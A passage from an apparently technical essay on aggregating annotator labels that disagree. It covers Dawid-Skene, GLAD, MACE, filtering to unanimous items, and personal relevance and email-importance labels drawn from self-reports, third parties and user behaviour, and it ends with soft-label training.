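The steps alternate until the estimates stop changing, and each item then gets its most probable label. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". *Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) made it up to eight times faster, with similar accuracy, by assigning each item only its most probable label after each E-step.

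Passonneau and Carpenter work through an E-step in which the model overrules two raters out of three. In terms of messages, their example looks like this:

| True label | Share of messages | Rater 1 marks it | Rater 2 marks it | Rater 3 marks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Not important | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Raters 1 and 2 mark a message as important and rater 3 doesn't. The score for "important" is 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and the score for "not important" is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Dividing each by their total gives a probability of only 0.11 that the message is important. The probability is low because raters 1 and 2 often mark unimportant messages as important, while rater 3 rarely misses an important one. Important messages are also rare, which lowers the probability further, but it would still be only 0.34 if half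 of all messages were important.

The error tables let the model use information that a vote discards. A rater who marks 90 percent of messages regardless of content has two identical rows in her table, which cancel out in the E-step, so her labels have no effect. A rater who is consistently too generous is still useful, because the model corrects for the generosity. A rater who always gives the opposite of the right answer is as informative as a perfect one, but if too many raters do this, the algorithm will treat their answers as correct.

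The likelihood doesn't rule that out, because swapping "important" and "not important" throughout the true labels and error tables leaves *L* unchanged. Which version the algorithm finds therefore depends on its starting point. Sinha and colleagues start from a majority vote. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the model to merge labels from two language models, and started from 400 labels by people. With only two raters, outside information like this is essential. For a yes-or-no label, their table of counts supplies three independent numbers, but the model has five to estimate. The counts alone therefore aren't enough to determine whether A or B is the more accurate judge of the 100 messages.

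With many raters, the model can produce usable labels from data that look poor. Passonneau and Carpenter had up to 25 crowd workers label which sense of a word each sentence used. They chose 45 words from a collection in which trained raters had sometimes agreed no better than chance. The model gave most sentences a label with high certainty, even for words on which the trained raters had agreed poorly, and the crowd's labels cost less than half as much. But that certainty depends on the assumption that raters make errors independently. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which raters tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, and the model would count each such miss as separate evidence.

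### What GLAD and MACE add

Dawid and Skene's model gives a rater the same error rates on every item. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced for yes-or-no labels, adds the difficulty of the item:

probability that rater *i* is right about item *j* = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

Here αᵢ is the rater's skill and 1/βⱼ is the item's difficulty. As an item gets harder, βⱼ approaches 0 and even the best rater's chance of being right approaches one half. A rater with an α of 0 is guessing, and one with a negative α tends to give the wrong answer.

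Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD in a simulation with 50 raters and 1,000 images. Every rater was right about the easy half of the images. On the hard half, good raters were right 95 percent of the time and poor ones 54 percent. Majority vote got 11.2 percent of the labels wrong, Dawid–Skene 8.4 percent and GLAD 4.5 percent. (The article reports 25 good raters for every poor one, but majority vote would then almost never fail, so the ratio was presumably the reverse.)

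The easy images explain the gap between the two models. They raise a poor rater's overall accuracy to 77 percent, compared with 97.5 percent for a good rater. Based on those averages, Dawid–Skene would give a good rater's vote about three times the weight of a poor rater's, but on the hard images it should get about 18 times the weight. Items in real rating data also seem to differ in difficulty. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, found that Dawid and Skene's model failed statistical tests of how well it fitted such data, while a model that also allowed for differences between items passed.

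MACE, from Hovy and colleagues, simplifies the rater instead. On each item a rater either copies the true label, with probability θᵢ, or "spams" by picking a label without regard to the truth:

*e*ᵢ(*l* | *c*) = θᵢ × [1 if *l* = *c*, otherwise 0] + (1 − θᵢ) × ξᵢ(*l*)

The term ξᵢ(*l*) is how often the rater picks label *l* when spamming. With four possible labels, MACE has four numbers to estimate for each rater and Dawid–Skene has 12. Having fewer numbers to estimate helps when each rater has labelled only a few items. Paun and colleagues tested another way to handle limited data, which moves the estimates for raters with few labels towards the average of the whole group. They found that models that describe individual raters generally did better than models that don't, but that if each rater is fitted entirely separately, the estimates can reflect chance patterns rather than the rater's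 habits.

When checked against expert labels on real data, these models were modestly more accurate than a majority vote. Hovy and colleagues report that MACE raised accuracy from 90 to 93 percent on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 93 to 94 percent on judging the order of events. On a set of word senses, both methods were right 99 percent of the time because nearly all the raters were accurate. GLAD's gain over voting was somewhat larger on a harder task, judging from a photograph whether a smile involves the muscle around the eyes. Its labels matched those of two certified experts on 78 percent of 160 images, compared with 72 percent for majority vote.

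Experts could supply an answer in all four tasks, so "spam" is a reasonable word there. But in MACE it covers every departure from the shared label, whatever the reason. Suppose a strict colleague marks only half of the important messages as important, and never marks an unimportant one. These labels exactly fit the model of a rater who spams half the time by choosing "not important".

### Overruling a rater who is right

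In a hypothetical office, A and B both mark the same 50 of 100 messages. C marks 35 of those and 15 others, so C differs from them on 30 messages. C runs payroll, while A and B deal with suppliers. C would give the same answers if asked to label the messages again.

Majority vote gives every message the label that A and B chose. Starting from these labels, the M-step of Dawid–Skene estimates that A and B have error rates of zero and that C is right 70 percent of the time. The next E-step therefore gives A and B's label a probability of 1 on every message, and the algorithm stops. The result rejects C's label with complete certainty on all 30 messages where C disagreed, although C made no mistake about C's own priorities. MACE would produce the same labels and estimate that C tried on about 40 percent of the messages and chose between the two labels at random on the rest.

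Consistent labelling would not raise C's estimated accuracy above 70 percent. If C gave all 100 messages the same labels again and the project added those labels to the data, the numerator and denominator of every fraction in C's error table would double, leaving the fractions unchanged. A test of fit would not reveal the problem either, because the solution reproduces exactly how often each combination of labels occurs. A colleague with different priorities and a colleague who errs 30 percent of the time can produce identical data.

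*NUTMEG* simulates the same failure on a larger scale. It splits 150 artificial raters into an 80 percent majority and a 20 percent minority, and gives each of 500 items five labels. On some items the two groups have different true labels. As the share of such items grew, majority vote, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two related models still recovered the majority's labels but recovered fewer of the minority's. Part of this loss follows from matching the majority. If the two groups truly differ on 30 percent of yes-or-no items, labels that match the majority's perfectly are right for the minority on only 70 percent.

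MACE also estimated each rater's reliability less accurately. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for the new model, which allows each group its own true label. A manager who relied on MACE's estimates could dismiss good raters for disagreeing with the majority.

Giving each group its own label requires enough raters from each group. In another simulation, with a minority of 30 percent, five labels per item recovered the minority's view 92 percent of the time. With a minority of 10 percent, even 15 labels per item did not reach that rate.

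Xu and Jurgens call merging labels a normative choice as well as a technical one, because it can erase minority views. I think this is right for personal importance, whether the labels are merged by an elaborate model or a majority vote. Dawid–Skene improves on a majority vote when raters are trying to report the same thing, but when they aren't, it uses its more precise weights to estimate a single correct label, which is the wrong goal.

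### The cost of one shared label

In the original table, A and B each marked 20 of 100 messages, and both marked 10 of the same ones. They disagreed on 20 messages, so a vote between them produces 20 ties, and someone has to choose a rule for breaking them.

Two measures show what each rule costs. Precision is the share of messages labelled important that really matter to a given person. Recall is the share of that person's important messages that get the label. If A's and B's marks correctly show what matters to them, the results are as follows:

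| A message counts as important if | Messages labelled important | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both marked it | 10 | 100% for each | 50% for each | 90% for each |
| Either marked it | 30 | 67% for each | 100% for each | 90% for each |
| Both marked it, or it is in a balanced half of the ties | 20 | 75% for each | 75% for each | 90% for each |
| A marked it | 20 | A 100%, B 50% | A 100%, B 50% | A 100%, B 80% |

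Under the "both" rule, each person misses 10 messages that matter to them. Under the "either" rule, each person sees all 20 messages that matter to them, plus 10 that matter only to the other. Accuracy is 90 percent in both cases because it counts a missed message and a needless one as equal errors. The rule that follows A also averages 90 percent across the two people. Any single label for a message they disagree on is wrong for exactly one of them, so every rule produces 20 errors in total. The rules differ only in who is affected and whether the errors are missed or needless messages.

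The choice therefore can't be based on accuracy, but it can be based on which error does more harm. The "either" rule is better if missing an important message does more harm than reading a needless one, which is likely for legal deadlines and less likely for alerts that wake people at night. The "either" rule gets worse as the group grows. If ten colleagues shared 10 important messages and each had 10 more that mattered to nobody else, it would label 110 messages important, and only 18 percent of them would matter to any one person. The "both" rule, extended to all ten, would label only the 10 shared messages and miss half of each person's important ones.

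Accuracy also understates the advantage of a personal label over a shared one. When A relabelled the messages, the new labels matched the old on 94 messages, only four more than a shared label does. But A's second round recovered 17 of the 20 messages that A first marked, or 85 percent, while the "both" rule recovers 50 percent.

### Keeping only unanimous items

A project can avoid breaking ties by discarding every item that caused one. When items have correct answers, this makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves fewer items labeled. If three raters are each independently right on 80 percent of yes-or-no items, they will be unanimous on 52 percent of them, and more than 98 percent of those unanimous labels will be right. MACE estimates how certain each label is, so a project can discard only the least certain items. Hovy and colleagues left out the least certain 10 percent and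 raised MACE's accuracy from 93 to 95 percent on the sentence task and from 94 to 97 percent on the order of events.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI assistant applies a user's stored preferences when they suit the recipient and task, and leaves them out when they don't. For example, a user may like jokes and emojis in everyday chat but not want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. Three of the researchers independently labelled whether each preference belonged in each context. All three agreed on 94.3 percent of the candidates, and they removed the rest.

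The filter makes the test's results easy to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86 percent of the preferences that it should have left out, and GPT-5.2 applied 41 percent. All three raters had agreed that each of those preferences was out of place, so differences in taste among them cannot explain these figures. If the data included contested cases, a developer would have to ask whether each failure was the assistant's mistake or a wrong label.

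But the filter also removed the cases that require the most judgement. For example, a distinctive layout might make a formal letter easier to read or might make it look unprofessional, and the filter dropped such cases because the raters disagreed about them. Yoon and colleagues had already cut their list of contexts from 49 to 39, dropping those in which the right answer depends on social or personal interpretation. One of these was negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner, where a joke could help or do damage depending on how the two get on. The 94.3 percent therefore measures agreement on cases the researchers had chosen for their clarity, and is weak evidence of how often people agree on such questions in general.

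The resulting score measures whether an assistant follows widely shared norms of formal writing, which is worth measuring. Yoon and colleagues describe the test as controlled and say it may not capture informal or socially delicate settings. For example, an assistant could score perfectly and still write badly to a former partner. The user profiles are also invented, so the researchers could not ask a real user whether a joke in a message to the bank was welcome.

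Dropping the contested items from A and B's messages would do more damage. It would remove every message that matters to only one of them and leave 80, of which 10 are important to both and 70 to neither. A filter built on the "both" rule and one built on the "either" rule would each score 100 percent on those 80, although the "both" filter misses half of the messages each person cares about. Researchers who drop contested items should at least report how many they dropped and what those items were like, and keep them as a separate set.

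### When one label is right

A single label is right when the question has a factual answer. For example, whether a message asks for a signature doesn't depend on who reads it. A rater who missed the request is wrong, and it makes sense to give less weight to raters who often make such mistakes. A diagnostic by Chew and colleagues can offer some support for the assumption that a question has one right answer. Even then, a vote or a model only estimates that answer, so it is better to open the message and check if someone can.

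A single label is also right when one rule must apply to everyone, as with a content policy or the rule for a shared inbox. Company messages had no correct urgency label until the prescriptive guideline defined one with its two criteria. Raters can misapply those criteria, and Dawid–Skene is a sensible way to find out who does. If the criteria don't settle a case, the guideline needs an addition, because a vote among the raters would settle only that case and leave the next rater with the same gap.

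If the office wants to show employees what matters to them but can run only one filter, it still needs a shared label, and it should choose between "both" and "either" by comparing the harm from each kind of error. It should also store every original label with the rater's name or code. Soft labels (the share of raters who chose each option) and models of individual raters require those records, and nobody can reconstruct them from the merged label.

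## Labels that hold for one person

A project that stores every label with its rater's name can build separate filters for A and B. This is worthwhile if their priorities differ enough. The filters also need good labels, which for A can come from A's own ratings, from what A does with the messages, or from someone else's guess about what matters to A.

### How much people differ

Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2009), in *Potential for Personalization*, asked 125 Microsoft employees to rate web search results by whether they personally would want them. The employees produced 699 sets of judgements on 119 queries. For each set, an employee rated at least 40 results, shown in random order, as "highly relevant", "relevant" or "not relevant".

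Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous queries. One person who chose the query "cancer" wanted to read about treatments, and another wanted to read about the star sign. But people also disagreed when their aims sounded the same. Three raters described what they wanted from the query "Microsoft" as "information about Microsoft, the company", "Things related to the Microsoft corporation" and "Information on Microsoft Corp". Of the 40 results, 26 were relevant to at least one of them, but two or more raters gave the same rating to only six of those 26. All three agreed on only one of the 26, the company's home page.

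Teevan and colleagues attribute this disagreement to descriptions that left out most of what the raters had in mind. That is plausible, but each person rated each result only once, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of inconsistency that Scholer and colleagues found in search assessors.

### Scoring a ranked list

To measure what these differences cost, Teevan and colleagues used nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which scores a ranked list from 0 to 1. Each result has a gain, here 2 if the person found it highly relevant, 1 if relevant and 0 if not. Gains count for less further down the list:

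DCG = *G*₁ + *G*₂/log₂ 2 + *G*₃/log₂ 3 + *G*₄/log₂ 4 + …

nDCG = (DCG of the list) / (DCG of the best possible order for that person)

The first two places count in full, the third counts 0.63, the fourth 0.50 and the fifth 0.43. Dividing each person's DCG by the best possible DCG for that person lets us compare scores between people who found many results relevant and people who found few.

Two people rated ten results for the query "slr digital camera". The best single list for both puts the results with the highest combined gain first:

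| Place | Weight | Result | Gain, searcher 1 | Gain, searcher 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Wikipedia, "DSLR" | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.00 | About.com, SLR cameras | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.63 | Canon, product page | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | About.com, camera gallery | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.43 | Wikipedia, "Digital single-lens reflex camera" | 1 | 0 |

Neither searcher wanted the other five results. Searcher 1 gets a DCG of 1 + 1 + 0.63 + 0.43 = 3.06 from this list. A list made for searcher 1 alone would put all four relevant results at the top and have a DCG of 3.13, so the nDCG of this list is 3.06/3.13 = 0.98. For searcher 2 it is 3.50/3.63 = 0.96. The average nDCG is 0.97, whereas a separate list for each searcher would have an nDCG of 1.00. Teevan and colleagues call this gap the potential for personalization.

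The gap grows as more people share a list, because each added person's favourites push someone else's down. For measures that didn't need ratings, such as clicks, the researchers could track the gap in groups as large as 23 people, and it was levelling off at that size.

nDCG is a lenient measure, so even a gap of 0.03 can matter. Suppose A and B share one list of their 100 messages. The 10 that both marked come first, the 20 that only one of them marked come next in random order, and the rest come last. The table also shows the ten colleagues from the earlier example, who have 10 important messages in common and 10 more each.

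| People sharing the list | Average nDCG | Each person's 20 important messages found in the first 20 places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11 |

Two people can therefore have an nDCG of 0.97 and agree on only half of the messages that matter to them. The messages they agree on are near the top of the ranking, where nDCG gives the most weight, and moving a message from 15th place to 25th lowers the score only slightly. The last column is more useful for somebody who stops reading after 20 messages.

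### How much of the gap a system can close

Much of the possible improvement needs no personal labels. In an earlier and smaller study, *Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2007) compared the search engine's ranking with the best rankings possible given the ratings. On five queries, the best single list for the group had a DCG 23 percent higher than the engine's, and each person's own best list had one 38 percent higher. A better shared list would therefore have provided more than half of the available gain.

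A real system also has to predict the ratings. Teevan and colleagues built one that combined the search engine's ranking with the text of documents, mail and web pages on the user's computer and the sites the user had visited. Its average nDCG over the 699 sets was 0.59, compared with 0.57 for the search engine alone. This gain was statistically significant but small compared with the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1.00. Without the engine's ranking, the system did worse than the engine, scoring 0.47 with the text alone and 0.53 with the visited sites alone.

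No system can close all of that gap, because a score of 1.00 requires predicting slips as well as preferences. When A labelled the 100 messages a second time, A repeated 17 of the 20 original marks. A list based on A's first marks would have an nDCG of only about 0.92 against the second set.

In a five-week trial with 170 employees, a special area above the normal search results showed either personalised results or the engine's own top three. People clicked in this area for 5.5 percent of queries when it showed personalised results and 4.3 percent when it showed the engine's. The two sets of queries also differed, which weakens this evidence. In most of the comparison queries, the software had shown the engine's results because it knew too little about the user to personalise.

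### Asking the recipient

The most direct way to get personal labels is to ask the person. In *Evaluating User Actions as a Proxy for Email Significance*, Alrashed, Lee and colleagues (2019) surveyed Microsoft Outlook users about mail they had received. Respondents rated messages picked at random from their latest 200 by how significant each had been when they first read it, on five levels from "insignificant" to "extremely significant". For personal mail, 118 people gave 5,774 ratings, and another 24 people gave 560 ratings of work mail.

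The guideline stressed that significance was the rater's own decision and tied most levels to time. A "very significant" message, for instance, was one the person would want to see within the hour or would return to several times in a week. That puts urgency and repeated use on one scale, though a person may reread a recipe all week without ever needing it urgently. It also defines significance partly by behaviour, which helps a study that sets out to predict significance from behaviour. Some people also had to recall how they had felt up to two months earlier.

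People often gave the same message different ratings. Alrashed and colleagues showed 998 of the personal messages to their owners more than once, four times on average, and measured the inconsistency as entropy. Entropy is 0 if a person always gives a message the same rating and 0.81 if one rating in four differs from the rest. The average was 0.35, which is what we would see if about 43% of the messages had one different rating in four and the others had none.

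The researchers then trained models to predict the ratings from actions such as reading, replying and deleting. When the same people's messages appeared in both training and test data, the predicted and actual ratings had a rank correlation of 0.315 for personal mail and 0.295 for work mail. For people not in the training data, the correlations fell to 0.265 and 0.177. The same action apparently means different things when different people do it, though 24 people are too few to estimate the size of the effect for work mail.

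Self-reports also have no outside check. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), a study of emotion labels, some writers' labels of their own feelings looked wrong, but the study kept them because nobody else could verify what the writers had felt.

### Asking somebody else

Relevance labels would ideally come from real searchers, but Thomas and Craswell (2023) point out in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that such labels are hard to collect at scale, so most experiments use third-party raters, who usually have no connection with the queries they judge. In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease instead had assessors bring queries from their own recent searches.

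A third-party rater who reads someone's mail sees the sender's name and the text, but doesn't know that the recipient settled the matter by phone that morning or that he always lets this sender wait. *Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) shows how much this missing context matters for different questions. Lucca labelled 231 messages from his own inbox, in Italian and English, and two outsiders independently labelled 60 of them without seeing his answers.

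| Question | Kappa with the owner, outsider 1 | Outsider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What type of message is it? | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| How urgent is it? | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Can the owner's software ignore it? | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Does it need a reply? | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The two outsiders could reliably tell a newsletter from a request, but they hardly agreed with Lucca on which messages he should answer. He marked 18 of the 60 messages as needing a reply, and each outsider marked five. Given those counts, kappa could not have exceeded 0.35 even if all five had been among his 18. The published kappas imply that his 18 included only three of one outsider's five and two of the other's. The outsiders therefore had a higher threshold than Lucca and also chose some messages that he had not.

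The sample was small and came from one inbox, and both kappas for replies have 95 percent intervals that include 0. Lucca also labeled messages by confirming or correcting suggestions from AI models, which may have influenced his answers. Still, the pattern is what we should expect if the text of a message determines its type but not whether a particular person will want to answer it.

### Watching what the recipient does

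Most systems use proxy labels, which they infer from behaviour such as opening or answering a message, instead of asking people. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, describes the classic example, Gmail's Priority Inbox, as it worked in 2010. Mail software has changed a great deal since, but the design still illustrates the approach clearly.

Priority Inbox predicted the probability *p* that a user would act on a message within a set window after it arrived. Opening the message, replying to it and correcting its label by hand all counted as actions. The window opened less than 24 hours after delivery, which gave people a chance to react, and closed after some days. Messages the user had no opportunity to see did not change the model. For other messages, the prediction error was 1 − *p* if the user acted and −*p* if not.

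The system then combined a model for all users with a model for each one:

*s* = Σ *f*ᵢ*g*ᵢ + Σ *f*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Each *f*ᵢ describes the message, for instance by how much of this sender's mail the user reads or whether the user started the thread. The shared weights *g*ᵢ come from everyone's mail, and the personal weights *w*ᵢ record only how the user differs from everyone else. Suppose the shared weights give the car-park notice an *s* of −1.4, which makes *p* 0.20. If the driver's personal weights add 2.0 to *s*, her *p* is 0.65, and if the cyclist's subtract 1.5, his is 0.05. A new user has no personal weights yet and gets 0.20. This is a basic form of partial pooling, in which predictions for people with few labels rely more on other people's labels.

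Each user also had a personal threshold for *s*, above which the system marked a message as important. Aberdeen and colleagues found that users varied widely in how much important mail they wanted, and that this preference couldn't be inferred from their actions. The system therefore adjusted a user's threshold immediately when they corrected several messages in the same direction.

They tested these parts on 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand:

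| Version | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Shared model only | 45% |
| With personal models | 38% |
| With personal models and thresholds | 31% |

People mostly mark a message by hand when the system has got it wrong, so these rates come from unusually hard cases. About 80 percent of the system's labels were right by its own measure, which counts a message as important if the user acted on it. The comparison between versions is more useful than either figure. The threshold, a single number per person, improved results as much as all the personal weights did.

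### How proxy labels go wrong

Replies are an obvious but poor proxy for importance. In the Outlook survey, Alrashed and colleagues tested how well replies alone identified messages that recipients had rated "very" or "extremely" significant.

| | Personal mail | Work mail |
|---|---|---|
| Significant messages that got a reply | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Messages with a reply that were significant | 41.6% | 62.5% |

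Nearly all the significant personal mail got no reply. A person may care a lot about a flight confirmation or a bank's security warning, but neither calls for an answer. More than half of the personal messages that people did answer were less than "very" significant. Some were presumably friendly notes that were quick to answer. About 30 percent of the raters had replied to none of the messages they rated, so a filter based on replies would have had nothing to learn from in their mail.

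Opens, by contrast, overstate how much mail is important. Aberdeen and colleagues noted that many Gmail users opened mail that was "interesting" but, by their own account, not important, so many of the system's apparent misses were correct from the user's point of view. Combining many actions helps, but Alrashed and colleagues still found messages with identical sets of actions whose ratings ranged from "insignificant" to "extremely significant".

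More data does not solve the problem either. Alrashed and colleagues also trained a model on actions from Outlook's logs, which covered hundreds of millions of accounts, to predict a message's significance when it arrives. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.265 with people's ratings of their personal mail. For about a third of those people, the model tended to rank messages higher when they had rated them lower.

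Clicks also depend on where an item appears and how many reactions from other people are shown with it, though neither makes the item more relevant to the reader. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) estimates that moving a news article from the bottom of a list to the top raises the chance of a click from 3.5–7.7 percent to 9.2–18.9 percent. Showing the highest instead of the lowest reaction count has a larger effect.

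This bias also hides differences between people. Teevan and colleagues found that the first two search results got many more clicks than people's ratings justified, while the ninth and tenth got too few. Because people saw the results in much the same order, they tended to click on the same ones, and the potential for personalization looked smaller when measured by clicks than by ratings. A company that relied on clicks could wrongly conclude that its users all want the same results.

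A system that ranks messages by its own predictions influences the behaviour it learns from. Suppose it puts the car-park notice at the bottom of the driver's inbox and she never scrolls that far. The system then treats the unopened notice as evidence that she doesn't care about parking, and ranks the next one just as low. Gmail's rule about having an opportunity to see a message helps if she was on holiday, but not if she was reading mail and overlooked the notice. Aberdeen and colleagues found a small sign of this effect. The system's measured accuracy was two or three percent higher among people who actively used Priority Inbox, which they attributed to the way it presented the mail. Ranking a small random share of messages higher than predicted would reveal some of the system's mistakes, but it would make users' inboxes slightly worse.

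Lucca's inbox software had an extreme form of the problem. The only labels it stored were ones that it had written itself, so nobody could have noticed from them that it was wrong. When he labelled the messages by hand, the stored message type was right for 28 percent of them. Always choosing the most common type would have been right for 57 percent. (He had picked the sample partly by the stored types, so the software's accuracy on ordinary mail may differ.)

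### Self-labels against behaviour

*PersoNo* (Zheng, Weng and colleagues, 2025) compared urgency labels from people's ratings with labels from their replies, using notifications for mixed-reality headsets, which overlay digital images on the wearer's surroundings. Each of 18 participants rated 90 text messages on a laptop as urgent or not. They also received 108 more messages through a headset while they doodled, brainstormed and did a reading test. The software recorded a message as urgent if the participant pressed "Reply" within 30 seconds.

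For each person, a language model wrote a profile based on either the 90 self-labels or 90 of the messages from the headset session. Other copies of the model used the profile to classify the remaining 18 headset messages.

| | Trained on self-labels | Trained on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| Urgent messages missed | 43.2% | 55.0% |
| Non-urgent messages wrongly flagged | 17.9% | 7.7% |

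The difference in accuracy was about four of the 324 test messages and was not statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues conclude that self-labels can replace behavioural data, which would spare users the weeks of observation that earlier systems needed. They propose using self-labels for new users at first and adjusting to their behaviour later.

The proposal is sensible, but the experiment can't show which source better captures what is urgent to a person. Both classifiers had to predict whether someone would reply within 30 seconds, so replying was both the definition of urgency and one of the two sources. Even self-labels that recorded urgency perfectly would have scored worse whenever a participant ignored an urgent message or answered a trivial one. Participants did both. Three said they replied more when the task bored them, and another reported sometimes ignoring important messages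 to avoid seeming constantly available. A fair comparison would need a third measure, such as asking participants the next day which messages they were glad to have seen at once.

Finding no significant difference among 18 people also doesn't prove that the sources are equally good. The participants were 18 to 27 years old. The researchers took the messages from a public collection of texts and added the names of the participants' real friends and supervisors, so nobody was waiting for an answer.

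The clearest result was that accuracy rose to 81.5 percent, and the share of urgent messages missed fell to 38.1 percent, when the behavioural data included what the participant had been doing. The self-labels lacked this information because participants gave them at a laptop, while doing nothing that a message could interrupt.

### Inboxes and notifications today

Personal ranking is now a standard feature of email apps. *Argo* (Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Outlook uses behaviour to divide mail into a "Focused" and an "Other" tab, and that Apple Mail highlights messages it considers important or urgent. The importance labels in *Argo*'s own tests came from a language model. Google has added an AI Inbox to Gmail that picks out important mail and lists things to do. It began reaching English-speaking business users in the United States in October 2026 (Mehta, 2026,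 *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*). *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google is also working on letting its Gemini model carry out those tasks, though it would still ask the user before sending an email or marking a task as done.

Mistakes about importance do more harm when software acts on them. A ranking error can put an important message too far down the page, but an assistant that treats the message as unimportant may leave it out of the summary.

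Companies still often judge such systems by users' behaviour. *UniPinRec* (2026) describes a new ranking model at Pinterest, a site for collecting images, which the company tested on its notifications. People opened 0.91 percent more of the notifications on their phones and saved 3.84 percent more of the images that notifications led them to. People who had stopped using the site opened 1.72 percent more notifications. These results are good for Pinterest, which wants lapsed users back, but they don't show that the notifications mattered to the people who received them, since people can open a notification just out of curiosity.

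### Few labels, new users and changing priorities

People rarely volunteer labels. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users of an AI research tool gave a thumbs up or down on fewer than 2 percent of its reports, so the researchers used clicks instead. Short surveys may not help either. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news service that got very few answers to its weekly questionnaires, even though it kept them brief.

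A motivated person can still build a useful classifier from their own labels. Lucca trained a simple one on his, using a set of labels that a user could produce in an afternoon. It predicted whether a message needed a reply with 83 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for always answering "no". It had the highest accuracy of the systems he tested on every question, though its lead over at least one large commercial model was never statistically significant. When he scored the systems against the outsiders' labels instead, the classifier lost its lead on urgency and on whether to reply, act or ignore. Part of its advantage came from having learned his habits, which a general model has no information about.

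The important cases are the hardest to learn because they are rare. Only 11 of Lucca's 231 messages were highly urgent. His classifier missed 12 of the 68 messages that needed a reply or some other action, while the best general model missed three. He then set the classifier's threshold on the assumption that missing such a message is ten times as bad as creating a needless task. It then missed seven but left 33 unimportant messages in the inbox instead of four, and only the owner can judge whether that is better.

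New users have no labels. A shared model gives them a starting point, but it works best for people whose habits resemble the majority's. Lucca found that copying a sender's relationship to him, such as client or supplier, from earlier messages from the same address was right 98.6 percent of the time. But this was possible for only 63 percent of his messages, and it would be impossible for someone with no labelled contacts. He suggests that software should ask the user about a new sender instead of guessing. The answer would then supply a label for every later message from that address.

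Labels also go out of date. Lucca wrote descriptions of his projects for the software, and within weeks 13 of 352 messages belonged to projects that hadn't existed when he wrote the descriptions. A system can give recent labels more weight, but it then has fewer to learn from, and one unusual week can skew its predictions. The payroll clerk's priorities change at the end of every month and change back a few days later. A model that relies mostly on recent labels would have to relearn them each time unless it also used the date.

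Privacy limits who can label the messages and who can check the results. Google's engineers looked only at the data and models of their own accounts when they tuned Priority Inbox. Alrashed and colleagues recorded no message content and let people skip any message they were uncomfortable about. Lucca left out private family mail, has not released the messages, and added a step to remove secrets after a trial export turned out to contain a password. These precautions are reasonable, but they can keep important messages out of the data. A message from a doctor or a divorce lawyer may matter more to its recipient than anything else that month, and is among the most likely to be missing. Deleting the messages after training doesn't remove the privacy risk entirely, because a personal model's weights still reflect whom its owner hears from and what they write about.

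## Training models on labels that disagree

Because most people supply few labels, developers usually train one model on merged labels from many raters. That model can learn only the views that remain after merging. Several other training methods preserve more of the raters' views but need more data.

### What a merged label teaches

Suppose 60 percent of an office's staff cycle to work and 40 percent drive. Drivers mark every car-park notice as important, cyclists mark none, and five colleagues picked at random label each notice. Drivers will be the majority of raters on about 32 percent of the notices, so a majority vote will label those notices important, although all the notices are alike and nobody made a mistake. A model given only the text can't predict the labels, because they depend on who rated each notice. It will give every notice about a 0.32 probability of being important and,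 with the usual cut-off of 0.5, hide them all from the drivers.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes the same problem in hate speech data. Two posts that contain the same phrase may get opposite merged labels because different raters formed the majority, even if each rater was consistent.

The outcome also depends on which raters the developer hired. If nine in ten of the office's raters had been drivers, the vote would have marked almost every notice as important. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) examined a model that scored the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 4, trained on merged labels from a pool that was about 74 percent White. Its scores differed from individual ratings by an average of 0.87 points for White raters and 1.12 for Black raters. A group's size can't be the whole explanation, because the error was only 0.83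 for Asian raters, who were also a small minority.

### Soft labels

The simplest alternative is to train on the share of raters who chose each option. If *p*ᵢ(*c*) is the share who gave item *i* the label *c*, and *q*ᵢ(*c*) is the probability that the model gives that label, training minimises

loss = −Σᵢ Σ_c *p*ᵢ(*c*) log *q*ᵢ(*c*)

Suppose three of five raters marked a message as important. With a merged label, the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for "important" approaches 1. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.60, where it is 0.67 (using natural logarithms), and rises to 1.23 at 0.95. Soft labels therefore penalise predictions that are more confident than the raters' votes support. On the car-park notices, the model would learn to predict 0.40, the true share of drivers.

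This method needs several labels per item but not the raters' names. Treating each label as a separate training example, without names, has the same effect, except that items with more labels carry more weight. The model predicts how a group would split, and applying a cut-off of 0.5 turns that prediction back into a majority vote. A share based on five raters is rough. If 40 percent of all staff would mark a message, a sample of five will quite often give a share of 0.2 or 0.6.

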